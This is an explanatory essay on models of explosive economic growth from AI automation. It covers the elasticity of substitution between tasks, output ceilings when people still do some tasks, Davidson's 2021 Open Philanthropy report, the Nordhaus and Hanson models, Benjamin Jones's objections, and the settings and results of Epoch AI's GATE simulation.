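# Task substitution and automation assumptions in models of explosive growth from AI

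## What do the elasticity of substitution and the automated share do in a growth model?

In the economics of artificial intelligence, explosive growth means that gross world product, the combined output of all countries, grows by more than 30 per cent a year. World output now grows by about 3 per cent a year and doubles every 23 or 24 years. At 30 per cent, it would double in a little over two and a half years. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review from the research organisation Epoch AI, tighten the definition slightly by requiring output to be 30 per cent above its highest level in any earlier year, so that a fast recovery from a disaster does not count.

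Output per person in the industrial countries has grown at a roughly constant rate for two centuries, and most growth theory starts from that fact. Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in their survey of the theoretical literature, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, that the world's growth rate has risen over a longer period, so constant growth is not inevitable. AI might end the period of constant growth by changing which inputs an economy can expand.

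An input is accumulable if investing output increases its stock. Machines are accumulable because a firm can use its revenue to buy more of them. Human workers are not, at least on the timescale of an investment. If the number of machines grows while the number of workers stays fixed, each additional machine adds less output than the last, and growth from investment alone gradually stops. AI that could do a worker's whole job would make labour accumulable too, since a firm could get more of it by buying more computers. Erdil and Besiroglu find that standard growth models generally give explosive growth in that case.

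In the harder case, machines can do many kinds of work but people still have to do the rest. How fast an economy could then grow depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. It also depends heavily on the share of work that machines can do and how fast that share rises.

### Tasks and the CES function

Most of the models divide work into tasks. A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can do, and output comes from a continuum of them, laid out from 0 to 1 so that "a tenth of all tasks" has an exact meaning. The economist Joseph Zeira built an early model of this kind in 1998. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, turned it into the version that several later papers on AI build on. Before automation, only labour can do a task. Afterwards one unit of machinery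 can replace one unit of labour. The fraction of tasks that machines can do is the automated share, and f will stand for the remainder, the non-automated share. (The letters vary. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI investment and automation, f is the automated share itself.)

A production function turns the amounts of all these tasks into a single figure for output. The usual choice is the CES function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution":

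Y = A × (average of xᵢ^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, xᵢ is the amount of task i done, and A is the general level of productivity. The elasticity of substitution is σ, and the substitution parameter ρ is σ converted to the form used in the algebra.

Trammell and Korinek define σ by how buyers respond to relative prices. If one input becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to another, buyers use σ per cent more of it relative to the other. At σ = 0 they do not respond, as with left and right shoes. As σ grows towards infinity, the inputs become perfect substitutes, and buyers use only the cheaper one. The inputs are complements when σ is below 1, which makes ρ negative, and substitutes when σ is above 1, which puts ρ between 0 and 1. The case σ = 1 is called the Cobb-Douglas function. The relationship between σ and ρ is not linear. A σ of 0.5 corresponds to a ρ of −1,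 and a σ of 0.2 to a ρ of −4.

The sign of ρ matters because a negative power shrinks as its base grows. If ρ is −1 and the economy does a thousand times as much of some task, that task's term in the average falls to a thousandth of its old value. It cannot fall below zero, and the terms for the scarce tasks remain. Average speed on a journey follows the same formula. A driver who covers half the road at infinite speed still needs the old time for the other half, so the average speed only doubles.

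With σ = 0.5, doubling the relative supply of an input cuts its relative price to a quarter, so spending on it halves relative to spending on the rest. Aghion and colleagues connect this with "cost disease", William Baumol's observation in 1967 that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture, often shrink as a share of the economy while slow ones, including many services, expand. Growth then depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve, which economists call a bottleneck or a weak link. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a simple example in which output is infinite on all but one of a finite list of complementary tasks, and total output equals the output of the remaining task.

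One reason to assume complements is that the estimates Trammell and Korinek cite for capital and labour put σ well below 1. The assumption is also convenient, because with σ above 1 in research, people are not a necessary input, and ordinary capital accumulation is enough to produce explosive growth even without further automation. Aghion and colleagues give this as one reason for treating σ below 1 as the natural case. Trammell and Korinek object to this kind of reasoning, which they trace to a norm among economists of studying only models with roughly constant long-run growth. Their objection seems fair, but it doesn't undermine the estimates.

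### The ceiling on output

To see how automation affects output, suppose people initially do every task in an economy. L workers spread themselves evenly across the tasks, each task gets L units of work, and output is A × L. AI then automates all but a fraction f of the tasks, with unlimited machine input on the automated ones.

When σ is below 1, the terms for the automated tasks fall to zero, leaving only the fraction f of tasks that are not automated in the average. Output becomes A × f^(1/ρ) × x, where 1/ρ equals −σ/(1 − σ) and x is the amount of labour on each remaining task. Output therefore depends on what the displaced workers do, since this affects x.

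If they cannot move to other tasks, x stays at L. Output rises by the factor

f^(−σ/(1−σ)).

If they all move to the tasks that still need people, each of those tasks gets L/f units of labour. That contributes a further factor of 1/f, and output rises by

f^(−1/(1−σ)).

Suppose machines can do half of all tasks and σ is 0.5. The exponents are then −1 without reallocation and −2 with it, so output doubles if the workers stay put and quadruples if they move. Machine labour is free and unlimited on half of everything, and yet output rises only fourfold, because people still have to do the other half. Other values give very different ceilings:

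| σ | Non-automated share f | Output multiple if workers move | Output multiple if workers stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 18 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 32 | 16 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

We can therefore infer very little about output from a claim that AI will automate 90 per cent of tasks unless we also know σ. If σ is 0.2 and workers stay in their current tasks, that much automation does not even double output. If σ is 0.8, the ceiling on output is so high that some other limit would bind first, and if σ is 1 or above, there is no ceiling.

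The gap between the two right-hand columns is always 1/f, whatever the value of σ. Erdil and Besiroglu, who base one of their three arguments for explosive growth on this ceiling, assume that inputs move freely between tasks, as do Aghion and colleagues. That assumption is reasonable over decades but strong over five years, because a translator can't quickly retrain as an electrician. *GATE* treats reallocation as a separate question, with only modest expected effects on the path of output. That is plausible in a model where automation eventually covers every task, because limits on moving workers between tasks stop mattering once no task needs a person.

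*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) studies how the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI able to do every task people can do) might affect output and pay. It derives the expression for the ceiling as an upper limit on the wage too, assuming workers can move freely. When machines are so abundant that another one would add nothing to output, they earn nothing, and all output goes to the people who do the remaining tasks.

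### From a ceiling to a growth rate

A fixed ceiling cannot support lasting growth. It has to keep rising, and in this model it rises when f falls. Suppose f shrinks at a steady proportional rate m, so that each year machines take over a fraction m of the tasks people still do. The growth rate of a power is the exponent times the growth rate of its base, and the base here grows at −m. Output at the ceiling therefore grows at

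m/(1 − σ) if workers move, and mσ/(1 − σ) if they stay.

With m at 5 per cent and σ at 0.5, growth is 10 per cent a year with reallocation and 5 per cent without. The difference between the two rates is always m, the rate at which labour per remaining task grows. Trammell and Korinek derive the first formula in their own notation, as do Korinek and Suh. With σ still at 0.5, an m of 1 per cent gives 2 per cent growth, close to what advanced economies have experienced, and Korinek and Suh use those values for their business-as-usual scenario.

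Explosive growth of 30 per cent a year corresponds to a continuous rate of about 26 per cent. With σ at 0.5 and full reallocation of workers, reaching that rate requires an m of about 13 per cent, which halves the non-automated share about every five years. Without reallocation, m would have to be 26 per cent. With σ at 0.8 and full reallocation, an m of about 5 per cent is enough.

The economy changes a great deal even when this formula gives steady growth. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy that starts with no automation and then automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, fast enough to raise each worker's effective productivity by 2 per cent annually. Growth stabilises, and the automated share approaches 100 per cent without reaching it. Capital's share of income rises from zero and levels off at around a third. Workers end up doing a shrinking fraction of tasks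 but still earn about two-thirds of all income, because those tasks limit total output.

The rate m need not be constant. Suppose machines take over the same number of tasks each year, say 5 per cent of the original total, until none is left after twenty years. When half the tasks remain, those 5 points are a tenth of the remainder, so m is 10 per cent, and with σ at 0.5 the formula gives 20 per cent growth. When a tenth remain, m is 50 per cent and growth is 100 per cent. The ceiling on output also rises more in the later stages. Automating the first half of tasks multiplies it by 4, and automating the next four-tenths multiplies it by a further 25. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. In his example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly,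 but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

### When machines are scarce

All of these formulas assume unlimited machine input, and real machines cost money. Korinek and Suh work with a finite stock of capital, K. When σ is 0.5 their production function takes a simple form:

Y = A / [(1 − f)²/K + f²/L]

The first term in the brackets measures the scarcity of machines and the second the scarcity of people. If f is 0.1, the ceiling is 100 times the original output. With 10 units of machinery per worker, output is only 11 times the original. With 100 units it is 55 times, and with 1,000 it is just over 92 times. Output cannot exceed the ceiling, but it could stay far below it for a long time.

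The function also applies only when machines do all the tasks they can do. This requires more machinery per automated task than labour per non-automated task, that is, K/L must exceed (1 − f)/f. Trammell and Korinek call this the automation condition. It becomes more demanding as automation proceeds and f falls. It requires more than one unit of machinery per worker at f = 0.5, more than nine at f = 0.1, and more than ninety-nine at f = 0.01. If the condition fails, some people go on doing work that machines could do, and a worker and a unit of machinery are worth the same. Output is then A × (K + L), which depends on neither the elasticity nor the automated share. Making another task automatable adds nothing because there is no spare machine to do it.

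Growth in that situation depends on how fast the economy can build machines. If it invests a fraction s of its output, and each unit of capital yields A units of output a year, capital and output can grow by no more than sA a year in the long run, ignoring depreciation. If s is 0.25 and A is 0.5, the limit is 12.5 per cent a year.

With steady automation, mobile workers and no other source of technical progress, long-run growth is the smaller of m/(1 − σ) and the rate at which capital can accumulate. Aghion and colleagues make the same point in a footnote, crediting the economist Pascual Restrepo. In the economy just described, with σ at 0.5, raising m above 6.25 per cent does not increase long-run growth. The 13 per cent that the simple formula requires for explosive growth would therefore not be enough on its own. The economy would also have to invest more than half its output, or get much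 more from each machine.

Full automation removes the ceiling. When f is zero, every input that matters can be accumulated and output is proportional to the stock of machines, so the rate of accumulation alone sets the growth rate. If A also keeps rising, for instance because machines improve, sA rises with it and growth accelerates without limit.

### Level effects and growth effects

Automation can also stop partway, for technical or legal reasons or because people prefer other people to provide some services. Capital then keeps accumulating for a while and output rises towards the new ceiling, but with m at zero the ceiling stays where it is. After that, any further growth has to come from other sources, such as general improvements in productivity.

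Growth theorists distinguish level effects from growth effects. A level effect raises output once without changing later growth. A growth effect changes the growth rate permanently, or at least for a long time. Automating half of all tasks and then stopping has a level effect, however large the jump in output. Automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year has a growth effect for as long as it continues.

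Whether more automation permanently raises growth or only raises the level of output can depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. In Zeira's Cobb-Douglas model, where σ is 1, long-run growth per worker equals g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of general productivity and α is the automated share. If g is 1 per cent, a one-time rise in α from one-third to two-thirds permanently lifts growth from 1.5 to 3 per cent. If σ is below 1, the same rise has no lasting effect on growth. Aghion and colleagues find a similar difference when research is automated. If research tasks are complementary and new ideas get harder to find, a one-time increase in automation only raises the level of output, whereas with σ at 1 it permanently raises growth. Zeira's model implies that growth and capital's share of income should both have risen as automation advanced, but neither did for most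 of the twentieth century.

A level effect can nonetheless clear the 30 per cent threshold if it arrives quickly. A fourfold rise in output is growth of 32 per cent a year if spread evenly over five years, and about 7 per cent if spread over twenty. A hundredfold rise, the ceiling for f = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, averages more than 30 per cent a year only if it takes seventeen years or less. Growth above the threshold counts as explosive under the annual definition, even if the economy returns to 3 per cent growth afterwards.

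## What did Open Philanthropy's 2021 report assume about substitution?

In June 2021 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, published Tom Davidson's report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), on whether gross world product could grow by more than 30 per cent a year before 2100. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated a chance of about 80 per cent that AI that speeds growth up to 20 or 30 per cent a year would be developed by 2100. Davidson examined whether economics gave strong reasons to reject such a high estimate and found none.

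Davidson works out, for each of several growth models, how well machines would have to replace people before growth accelerated, rather than assuming a single value of σ throughout the report. The forecast uses an extreme case, in which a machine can replace any worker at lower cost.

### Why AI might speed growth up

Davidson's historical argument starts from the rise in the world growth rate, which first passed 0.03 per cent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent around 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. Davidson explains this with a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, the ideas raised output, and the higher output fed more people. From about 1880, families in the richer countries had fewer children as incomes rose, so extra output stopped producing extra people and the growth rate levelled off. AI systems that could do people's work would restore the loop, because extra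 output could again produce extra labour.

The evidence for this loop is uncertain. Davidson accepts that the data before about 1500 are too poor to exclude slow, steady growth followed by a single jump around the industrial revolution. The report therefore also includes an argument from ignorance. Growth has risen greatly for reasons nobody fully understands, so 120 years of steady growth can't rule out another rise. This argument is a reason to give explosive growth some probability, but it doesn't help determine what AI would have to be able to do.

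Substitution matters most in the remaining argument, which uses models that economists built to explain the steady growth of the past century. When Davidson changes one assumption, so that capital can replace labour much more easily, these models typically produce explosive growth.

### Conditions for goods production and for research

Machines could replace people in making goods, in research, or in both, and the conditions for accelerating growth differ.

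Ideas are getting harder to find, which Davidson models with a parameter φ. When technology becomes 1 per cent more advanced, research effort has to rise by 1 − φ per cent to keep technology growing at the same rate. Davidson takes φ to be about −2, based on work by Bloom and colleagues on American research in the twentieth century, so research effort has to rise by about 3 per cent.

Whether the economy supplies that extra effort depends on how far it runs on inputs that investment can expand. Let a be the percentage by which goods output rises when the stock of machines rises by 1 per cent, and let b be the same figure for research. A 1 per cent advance in technology raises output directly by 1 per cent. Some of the extra output becomes new machines, which raise output again, and in the long run both output and the stock of machines rise by 1/(1 − a) per cent. Research effort then rises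 by b/(1 − a) per cent. Growth accelerates if

b/(1 − a) > 1 − φ.

Capital earns about 40 per cent of income, which suggests that a and b are both about 0.4. The left side is then 0.67, far below 3. In the Cobb-Douglas case, where σ is 1, growth accelerates only if capital's share rises above 0.75 in both goods production and research. Davidson thinks this is unlikely in the next couple of decades but possible by the end of the century.

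If σ is not 1, a and b change as machines accumulate. (Here σ measures substitution between capital and labour as a whole, not between tasks as in the previous section.) With σ above 1, machines gradually take over labour's contribution, and the figure rises towards the combined share of capital and labour, which is 0.9 because Davidson reserves a tenth of production for land and other natural resources. With σ below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck and the figure falls towards zero.

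If σ rises above 1 in both activities, a and b are both 0.9, the left side is 9, and growth accelerates. If σ rises above 1 only in research, a is zero and the left side is only 0.9. If it rises above 1 only in goods production, b is zero and so is the left side. In that last case, growth still accelerates if production needs no fixed input such as land, because a then reaches 1 and machines can expand output without diminishing returns, even though people still do the research.

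Davidson writes in the appendix that the figure of 9 is based on a and b adding up to 0.9, but the arithmetic works only if each is 0.9. The result also depends on the allowance for natural resources. If that allowance is 30 per cent instead of 10, the left side is 2.3 and growth doesn't accelerate.

Davidson nevertheless expects that automating research alone would lead to explosive growth, mainly because automated researchers could work out how to automate production too. Estimates of φ for computer hardware and machine-learning software are also around 0.8, so returns to research may diminish much more slowly in the technologies that make AI cheaper than in technology generally.

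*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) and *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson) each present a further model. In both, the modeller sets the rate at which technology improves, so there is no separate condition for research. The table includes them along with the task model described in the previous section.

| Model | Where machines replace people | What makes growth accelerate | Kind of result |
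|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | Part of goods production and research | Capital's share above 0.75 in both | Calibration; today's share of 0.4 falls short |
| CES | Goods production only | σ above 1 in goods production and no fixed input | Condition only |
| CES | Research only | σ above 1 in research and b > 1 − φ | Calibration; falls short at φ = −2 |
| CES | Goods production and research | σ above 1 in both and b/(1 − a) > 1 − φ | Calibration; passes at 0.9 and φ = −2 |
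| Nordhaus | Goods production | σ above 1 and steadily improving capital | Condition, with an illustrative simulation |
| Hanson | Goods production | Nothing; growth steps up to a higher steady rate | Calibration; 4.3 to 45 per cent a year |
| Tasks as complements | Goods production | Machines take over a rising fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and technology keeps improving | Condition only |

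Most of these conditions concern whether growth accelerates, not when it passes 30 per cent. Davidson notes that in some of the models, growth could take a few decades to pass that level even after machines can replace people completely.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus divides inputs into labour and "information capital", and assumes that all technical progress makes the capital more productive. If σ is below 1, capital's share of income and growth per person both fall towards zero. If σ equals 1, growth is steady. If σ is above 1, capital's share rises towards 100 per cent, output becomes proportional to effective capital, and the growth rate rises exponentially.

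To illustrate the timing, Nordhaus ran a simulation with a constant labour force, an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1.25 and capital productivity rising by 10 per cent a year. Growth rises slowly for decades and exceeds the range of the chart after about 70 years. The value of 1.25 is an example, not an estimate. Nordhaus's review of the evidence puts σ between capital and labour close to 1, and the data cannot show whether it is above or below 1.

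Because σ is so hard to measure, Nordhaus also looked in American data for other signs of an approaching acceleration:

- Productivity growth should be rising, but it peaked in the 1950s and has been slow since 1970.
- Capital should be growing faster than output, but the ratio of capital to output has drifted down since 1960.
- Hidden gains from information technology should appear as faster productivity growth in the industries that use it, and they do not.
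- Capital's share of income should be rising, and it is. At the pace since 2000 it would reach 80 per cent around 2100, and in the simulation growth passes 20 per cent a year at about that level.
- Information capital should be a growing part of all capital. It is, but on past trends it would take more than a century to dominate.

Nordhaus also checked whether consumers shift their spending towards goods that become cheaper. Across 89 categories of American consumption since 1929, spending shifted slightly away from those goods, as it would if goods were complements. This shift has lowered growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

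Davidson counts seven tests in the version Nordhaus published in 2021, five of them negative. He treats the results as evidence against explosive growth before 2040, but not later in the century. That seems reasonable, because the data end around 2015, before more recent AI systems could have had any effect, and a change that starts in one small industry may barely show up in national statistics at first.

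### Hanson's calibration

Hanson's paper, from 2001, has a full set of numbers. The production function is Cobb-Douglas, but an intelligent machine can replace a worker one for one. Labour's share of output is 25 per cent, ordinary computers have 2 per cent and other capital 50 per cent. The human population grows by 1.5 per cent a year and general technology by 1 per cent, while computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of 34.7 per cent a year. If h is the share of output that depends on human labour and c the share that depends on computers, growth in per cent a year is

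(1 + 1.5h + 34.7c)/(0.5 − c).

Before intelligent machines, h is 0.25 and c is 0.02, and the economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year. Afterwards, h is zero and c is 0.27, and the economy grows by 45 per cent a year, doubling every 18 months. Growth speeds up because a quarter of production has moved from an input that grows slowly to one that gets cheaper very fast.

Growth can still be explosive if people keep some jobs. If they keep jobs worth 5 percentage points of labour's 25 per cent share, output still doubles every 27 months. By Hanson's formula, growth passes the explosive threshold once machines take over about 70 per cent of labour's share. When σ is 1, the remaining human work slows growth but does not cap output.

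The rate at which computer prices fall matters at least as much. If the price halved every four years instead of every two, full replacement of labour would give about 28 per cent growth over a year, just short of explosive. In Davidson's simplified version of the model, growth likewise depends on how fast capital improves. With a tenth of production reserved for natural resources, full automation gives growth of nine times that rate, so if capital improves by 1 per cent a year, growth is only 9 per cent.

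Hanson also tried a variant in which technology improves with production experience. In this variant, a fall in labour's share from 25 to 24.1 per cent cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 24 per cent steady growth becomes impossible. The variant is a poor guide to timing because a change of one percentage point alters its results so much. Hanson used the simpler version for the main estimates.

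### Tasks that only people can do

Davidson gives conditions on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between capital and labour, but he puts more weight on a different route to explosive growth, in which AI automates separate tasks very quickly. Because the tasks are complements, he has to answer the objection of Aghion and colleagues that a bottleneck could hold growth back.

Davidson replies that growth can accelerate even if full automation never arrives. Machines might take over half of all tasks in one year, two-thirds of the rest the next year, and three-quarters of what is left the year after. The automated share would then be 50, 83 and 96 per cent, and would keep approaching 100. Davidson calls this plausible but doesn't predict it, and gives no dates. Hanson doesn't give a starting date either, but says machines could go from doing a quarter of job types to three-quarters in four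 years if computer prices halve every two years, output per person grows by 22 per cent a year, and people's advantage over computers is three times as large in the harder jobs as in the easier ones.

Some tasks, such as those of carers or priests, might never be automated because customers want a person to do them. Growth couldn't then rise without limit, but Davidson expects it could still be explosive for a while. Care work is a small part of the economy today, and other output could expand enormously before care accounted for most spending. The peak growth rate would depend on how quickly machines take over the other tasks, how fast capital accumulates, how many tasks are left to people, and how good people already are at them.

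Davidson also doubts that the share of income spent on automated goods would ever fall towards zero, as it does when tasks are complements. States that compete for power would keep buying automated goods such as weapons and the means of controlling resources. If they always spent a fixed share of income on automated goods, the economy would behave as though σ were 1, with no ceiling. The argument is good, but a small fixed share would add little to growth. If a tenth of spending goes to automated goods, the growth rate of their output has to rise by ten percentage points to add one point to total growth.

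### The probability of explosive growth

Davidson concludes, "I assign > 10% probability to explosive growth occurring this century." This estimate combines a chance of more than 30 per cent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with a chance of more than one-third that explosive growth follows if it does.

An appendix gives a central estimate of about 30 per cent for a stricter event, in which output per person grows by more than 30 per cent a year for over ten years, starting before 2100. The calculation begins with a "virtual worker", meaning AI that can do anything a top-quality human worker could do remotely. Davidson puts the chance of having one by 2080 at about 45 per cent. If it arrives, he gives an 80 per cent chance that it tends to cause explosive growth and a 25 per cent chance that an unforeseen bottleneck prevents it, which leaves 60 per cent. Multiplying 45 by 60 per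 cent gives 27 per cent, and a 2 per cent chance of explosive growth without such AI adds about one point. Davidson warns that on another day he might have given an answer as low as 15 per cent or as high as 60.

To judge the effect on growth, Davidson imagines robots that replace workers perfectly in both production and research. The conditions on σ support the 80 per cent figure, but the calculation has no separate branch for AI that does most tasks and leaves the rest to people. The chance of a bottleneck is also a rough judgement, and Davidson reports having researched the question very little.

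### Benjamin Jones's objection

Benjamin Jones, who wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, reviewed the report and thought 30 per cent growth very unlikely. In 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours with one combine harvester. Such machines have made food so cheap that farming has fallen from about half of American output to a couple of per cent. Further gains in farming therefore barely affect total output. Computing has improved by more than 30 per cent a year for decades, while productivity growth in the wider economy has, if anything, slowed.

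Jones also questions whether more machines always mean more output, even on a task they can do. AI might drive every car, but adding cars doesn't get anyone across town faster and may cause traffic jams. Getting there faster takes a new form of transport, and inventing one may require slow experiments. If an AI physicist needs a larger particle collider to test a theory, it has to wait for someone to build it. This challenges Davidson's models more deeply than the usual bottleneck argument does, because in those models output on an automated task grows in proportion to the machines assigned to it.

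Davidson answered that AI could deliver large gains before bottlenecks took hold. Expert advice in medicine, law or engineering is scarce, and software could supply it without much new infrastructure. Jones saw no reason for a delay, since the price of a service falls as soon as its supply expands. Jones calculated that making AI infinitely productive at half of all tasks would raise income per person by only 50 per cent. Davidson calculated a fourfold increase, using what he understood to be a standard ρ of −0.5, or a σ of two-thirds.

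The ceiling formulas from the previous section help to explain the gap. They give Davidson's fourfold rise in output if displaced workers stay where they are, and an eightfold rise if they all move to the remaining tasks. A rise of only 50 per cent corresponds to a σ of about 0.37 if no workers move. It is impossible if they all move, because twice as many people on each remaining task would at least double output whatever the value of σ. The formulas already include the fall in prices, so output can still rise fourfold even if Jones is right that there is no delay.

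Jones found 30 per cent annual growth more plausible if it lasted only about a decade, a duration close to the minimum in Davidson's forecast. Output would grow almost 14-fold in that time. If automation produced all of that growth and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were two-thirds, machines would have to take over about 58 per cent of tasks if displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, or 73 per cent if they did not. With a σ of 0.37 and no movement of workers, machines would have to take over almost 99 per cent.

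Jones and Davidson also disagree about the politics of automation. Jones expects doctors, lawyers and public employees to resist being replaced, as threatened workers often have. Davidson agrees that this could cause long delays but thinks that if one region allowed automation, it would grow so fast that others would copy it or fall far behind.

### From conditions to an automation path

The 2021 report leaves open how quickly machines would get from a few tasks to most of them. Davidson's compute-centric model of AI takeoff, from 2023, addresses this by tying the automated share to effective compute, the computing power used to train AI after adjusting for better algorithms. It introduced the FLOP gap, the number of powers of ten in effective training compute between AI that starts to automate further tasks and AI that can do them all. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer.)

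The size of the FLOP gap determines how fast tasks are automated as effective compute grows. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a gap of four powers of ten would take four years to cross and a gap of eight would take eight. Suppose also that the automated share rises evenly across the gap, σ is two-thirds and workers move freely between tasks. Machines could then do half of all tasks after two years with the narrower gap and after four with the wider one. By then the ceiling on output would have risen eightfold, or by 183 per cent a year in the first case and 68 per cent in the second. The economy probably couldn't build machines that quickly, so investment would limit growth before the remaining human tasks did. *GATE*, which also uses a FLOP gap, models that investment directly.

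## What values does GATE use, and what produces its growth rates?

*GATE*, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, simulates the world economy year by year from the start of 2025. A single decision-maker, called a social planner, divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery, AI chips, and research into better chips and software. The planner also divides computing power between training AI and running it. More training raises the share of tasks that are automated, running the trained AI adds to the labour supply, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

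With GATE's default settings, world output grows by 23 per cent in 2027. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is about 0.61, close to the two-thirds that Davidson used in his exchange with Benjamin Jones, so an unusual σ cannot explain the high growth rate.

### Buying computing power

At the start of the simulation, a dollar's worth of hardware performs about 10^18 FLOP a year. Research initially raises that figure by 27.5 per cent a year, while better software initially increases the useful work done per FLOP by 70 per cent a year. Software improvements apply to chips already in use, whereas hardware improvements apply only to chips bought afterwards. Hardware can improve by a factor of 100,000 in total and software by a factor of 10,000, and progress slows as each approaches its limit.

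Spending has sharply diminishing returns at this stage. By the model's formulas, doubling research spending makes efficiency improve only about 10 per cent faster. Chips also cost more when the world buys many at once. Adding as many chips in one year as the world already has would cost ten times their normal price. About 30 per cent of the stock wears out each year.

### The automation path

Most of the model's behaviour depends on the following settings. Epoch AI based the default ρ on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, and the initial automated share mainly on global spending on computing.

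| Setting | Default | Range offered to users |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution parameter ρ | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 |
| The same, as an elasticity σ | 0.61 | 0.17 to 0.83 |
| Initial automated share | 10% | 5% to 20% |
| Effective training compute for full automation | 10^36.5 FLOP | 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP |
| FLOP gap, as a fraction of the distance to full automation | 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Largest training run at the start of 2025 | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP |
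| Computing power for running AI in 2025 | 10^28 FLOP a year | 10^27 to 10^29 FLOP a year |

The largest training run in early 2025 was about 10.8 powers of ten short of the compute needed for full automation. The FLOP gap is 55 per cent of that distance, or about 5.9 powers of ten. The automated share therefore stays at 10 per cent until effective training compute passes roughly 10^30.5 FLOP, then rises by about 15 percentage points with each further power of ten until it reaches 100 per cent at 10^36.5.

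A smaller gap makes automation start later and then proceed faster, because the compute required for full automation stays the same. With a gap fraction of 0.4, the share of tasks automated starts rising at about 10^32.2 FLOP and gains 21 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. Lowering the requirement for full automation to 10^33 FLOP makes automation start and finish much sooner.

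AI can also do harder tasks if it runs for longer on each one. In *GATE*, using 100,000 times as much compute at run time can make up for a training run that is about 300 times (2.5 orders of magnitude) smaller. The thresholds apply to training compute after this adjustment, so a smaller training run can still meet them.

| Automated share | Adjusted compute (FLOP) | Training run needed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
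| 10%, about to rise | 10^30.6 | 10^28.1 |
| 30% | 10^31.9 | 10^29.4 |
| 50% | 10^33.2 | 10^30.7 |
| 70% | 10^34.5 | 10^32.0 |
| 100% | 10^36.5 | 10^34.0 |

The first row is closer to the starting point than it looks. The simulated economy begins with 10^28 FLOP a year for running AI, which is 200 times the size of the largest training run, and the planner can use it for training instead. One year of that compute would almost be enough to make new tasks automatable.

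This fits poorly with how Epoch AI chose the threshold. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI places the start of further automation about where current trends in training compute would lead after a decade, but the default simulation has 23 per cent growth in its third year.

### Digital workers

The planner runs "digital workers" on whatever computing power it doesn't use for training. One digital worker is the amount of AI that does as much of a task as one person. The easiest task requires 10^15 FLOP a year for each digital worker and the hardest 10^24, an estimate loosely based on the human brain. At 2025 hardware prices, the chips for one digital worker would cost a tenth of a cent for the easiest task and about a million dollars for the hardest. Better hardware and software then bring these costs down.

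A task needs more computing power than this minimum if AI can do it only by running for longer. The task halfway along the scale has a minimum of 10^19.5 FLOP a year for each digital worker, which AI achieves once the largest training run reaches 10^33.2 FLOP. If the largest run is ten times smaller, the task needs 100 times the minimum. If it is 10^30.7 FLOP, the task needs 100,000 times the minimum, and with any less training AI cannot do the task at all.

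A task is therefore very expensive to automate when AI first becomes able to do it, and people may still do most of the work. GATE's automated share counts every task that AI could do, including those it does little of so far.

### Combining tasks with capital

Within an automated task, people and digital workers simply add up, so ten digital workers and five people do the work of fifteen people. A CES function with ρ at −0.65 then combines all the tasks into one quantity of labour, T. Finally, a Cobb-Douglas function combines that labour with ordinary capital, K:

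Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

A is general productivity, which stays constant. The exponent 0.65 is labour's share and is unrelated to the value of ρ. Users can add a fixed input such as land, but the default leaves it out.

Because of the outer function, extra labour raises output less than proportionally until capital catches up. The paper gives an example in which ρ is −0.5 and a third of tasks have unlimited labour, and says that total output rises to 2.25 times its old level. Strictly, that figure is the rise in T. Output would rise to only about 1.7 times its old level if capital stayed the same, and to 2.25 times once capital had grown in proportion.

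The ceiling formulas from the first section need the same adjustment. Suppose digital workers are unlimited on every automated task and capital has not yet grown. With GATE's defaults, output rises by a factor of f^(−1.65) if displaced people move to the remaining tasks, and by f^(−1) if they stay where they are, where f is still the non-automated share of tasks. Automating half of all tasks roughly triples output in the first case and doubles it in the second.

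### Growth in the default simulation

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth in GATE can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI can do only 30 per cent of tasks. Growth passes 30 per cent a year, the threshold for explosive growth, when AI can do between 50 and 70 per cent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho had expected the model to produce explosive growth eventually, but were surprised to see such large effects well before full automation.

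GATE's developers do not believe its dates, and they consider the default result of 23 per cent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. The hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast about the model, were just as incredulous. In its launch announcement for *GATE*, Epoch AI gives a broader range, with growth at 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 per cent during automation, and recommends treating the results as a qualitative picture of how automation might unfold.

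If automation stopped at 30 per cent of tasks, it would raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, so the 20 per cent growth at that point depends on how fast the automated share is rising.

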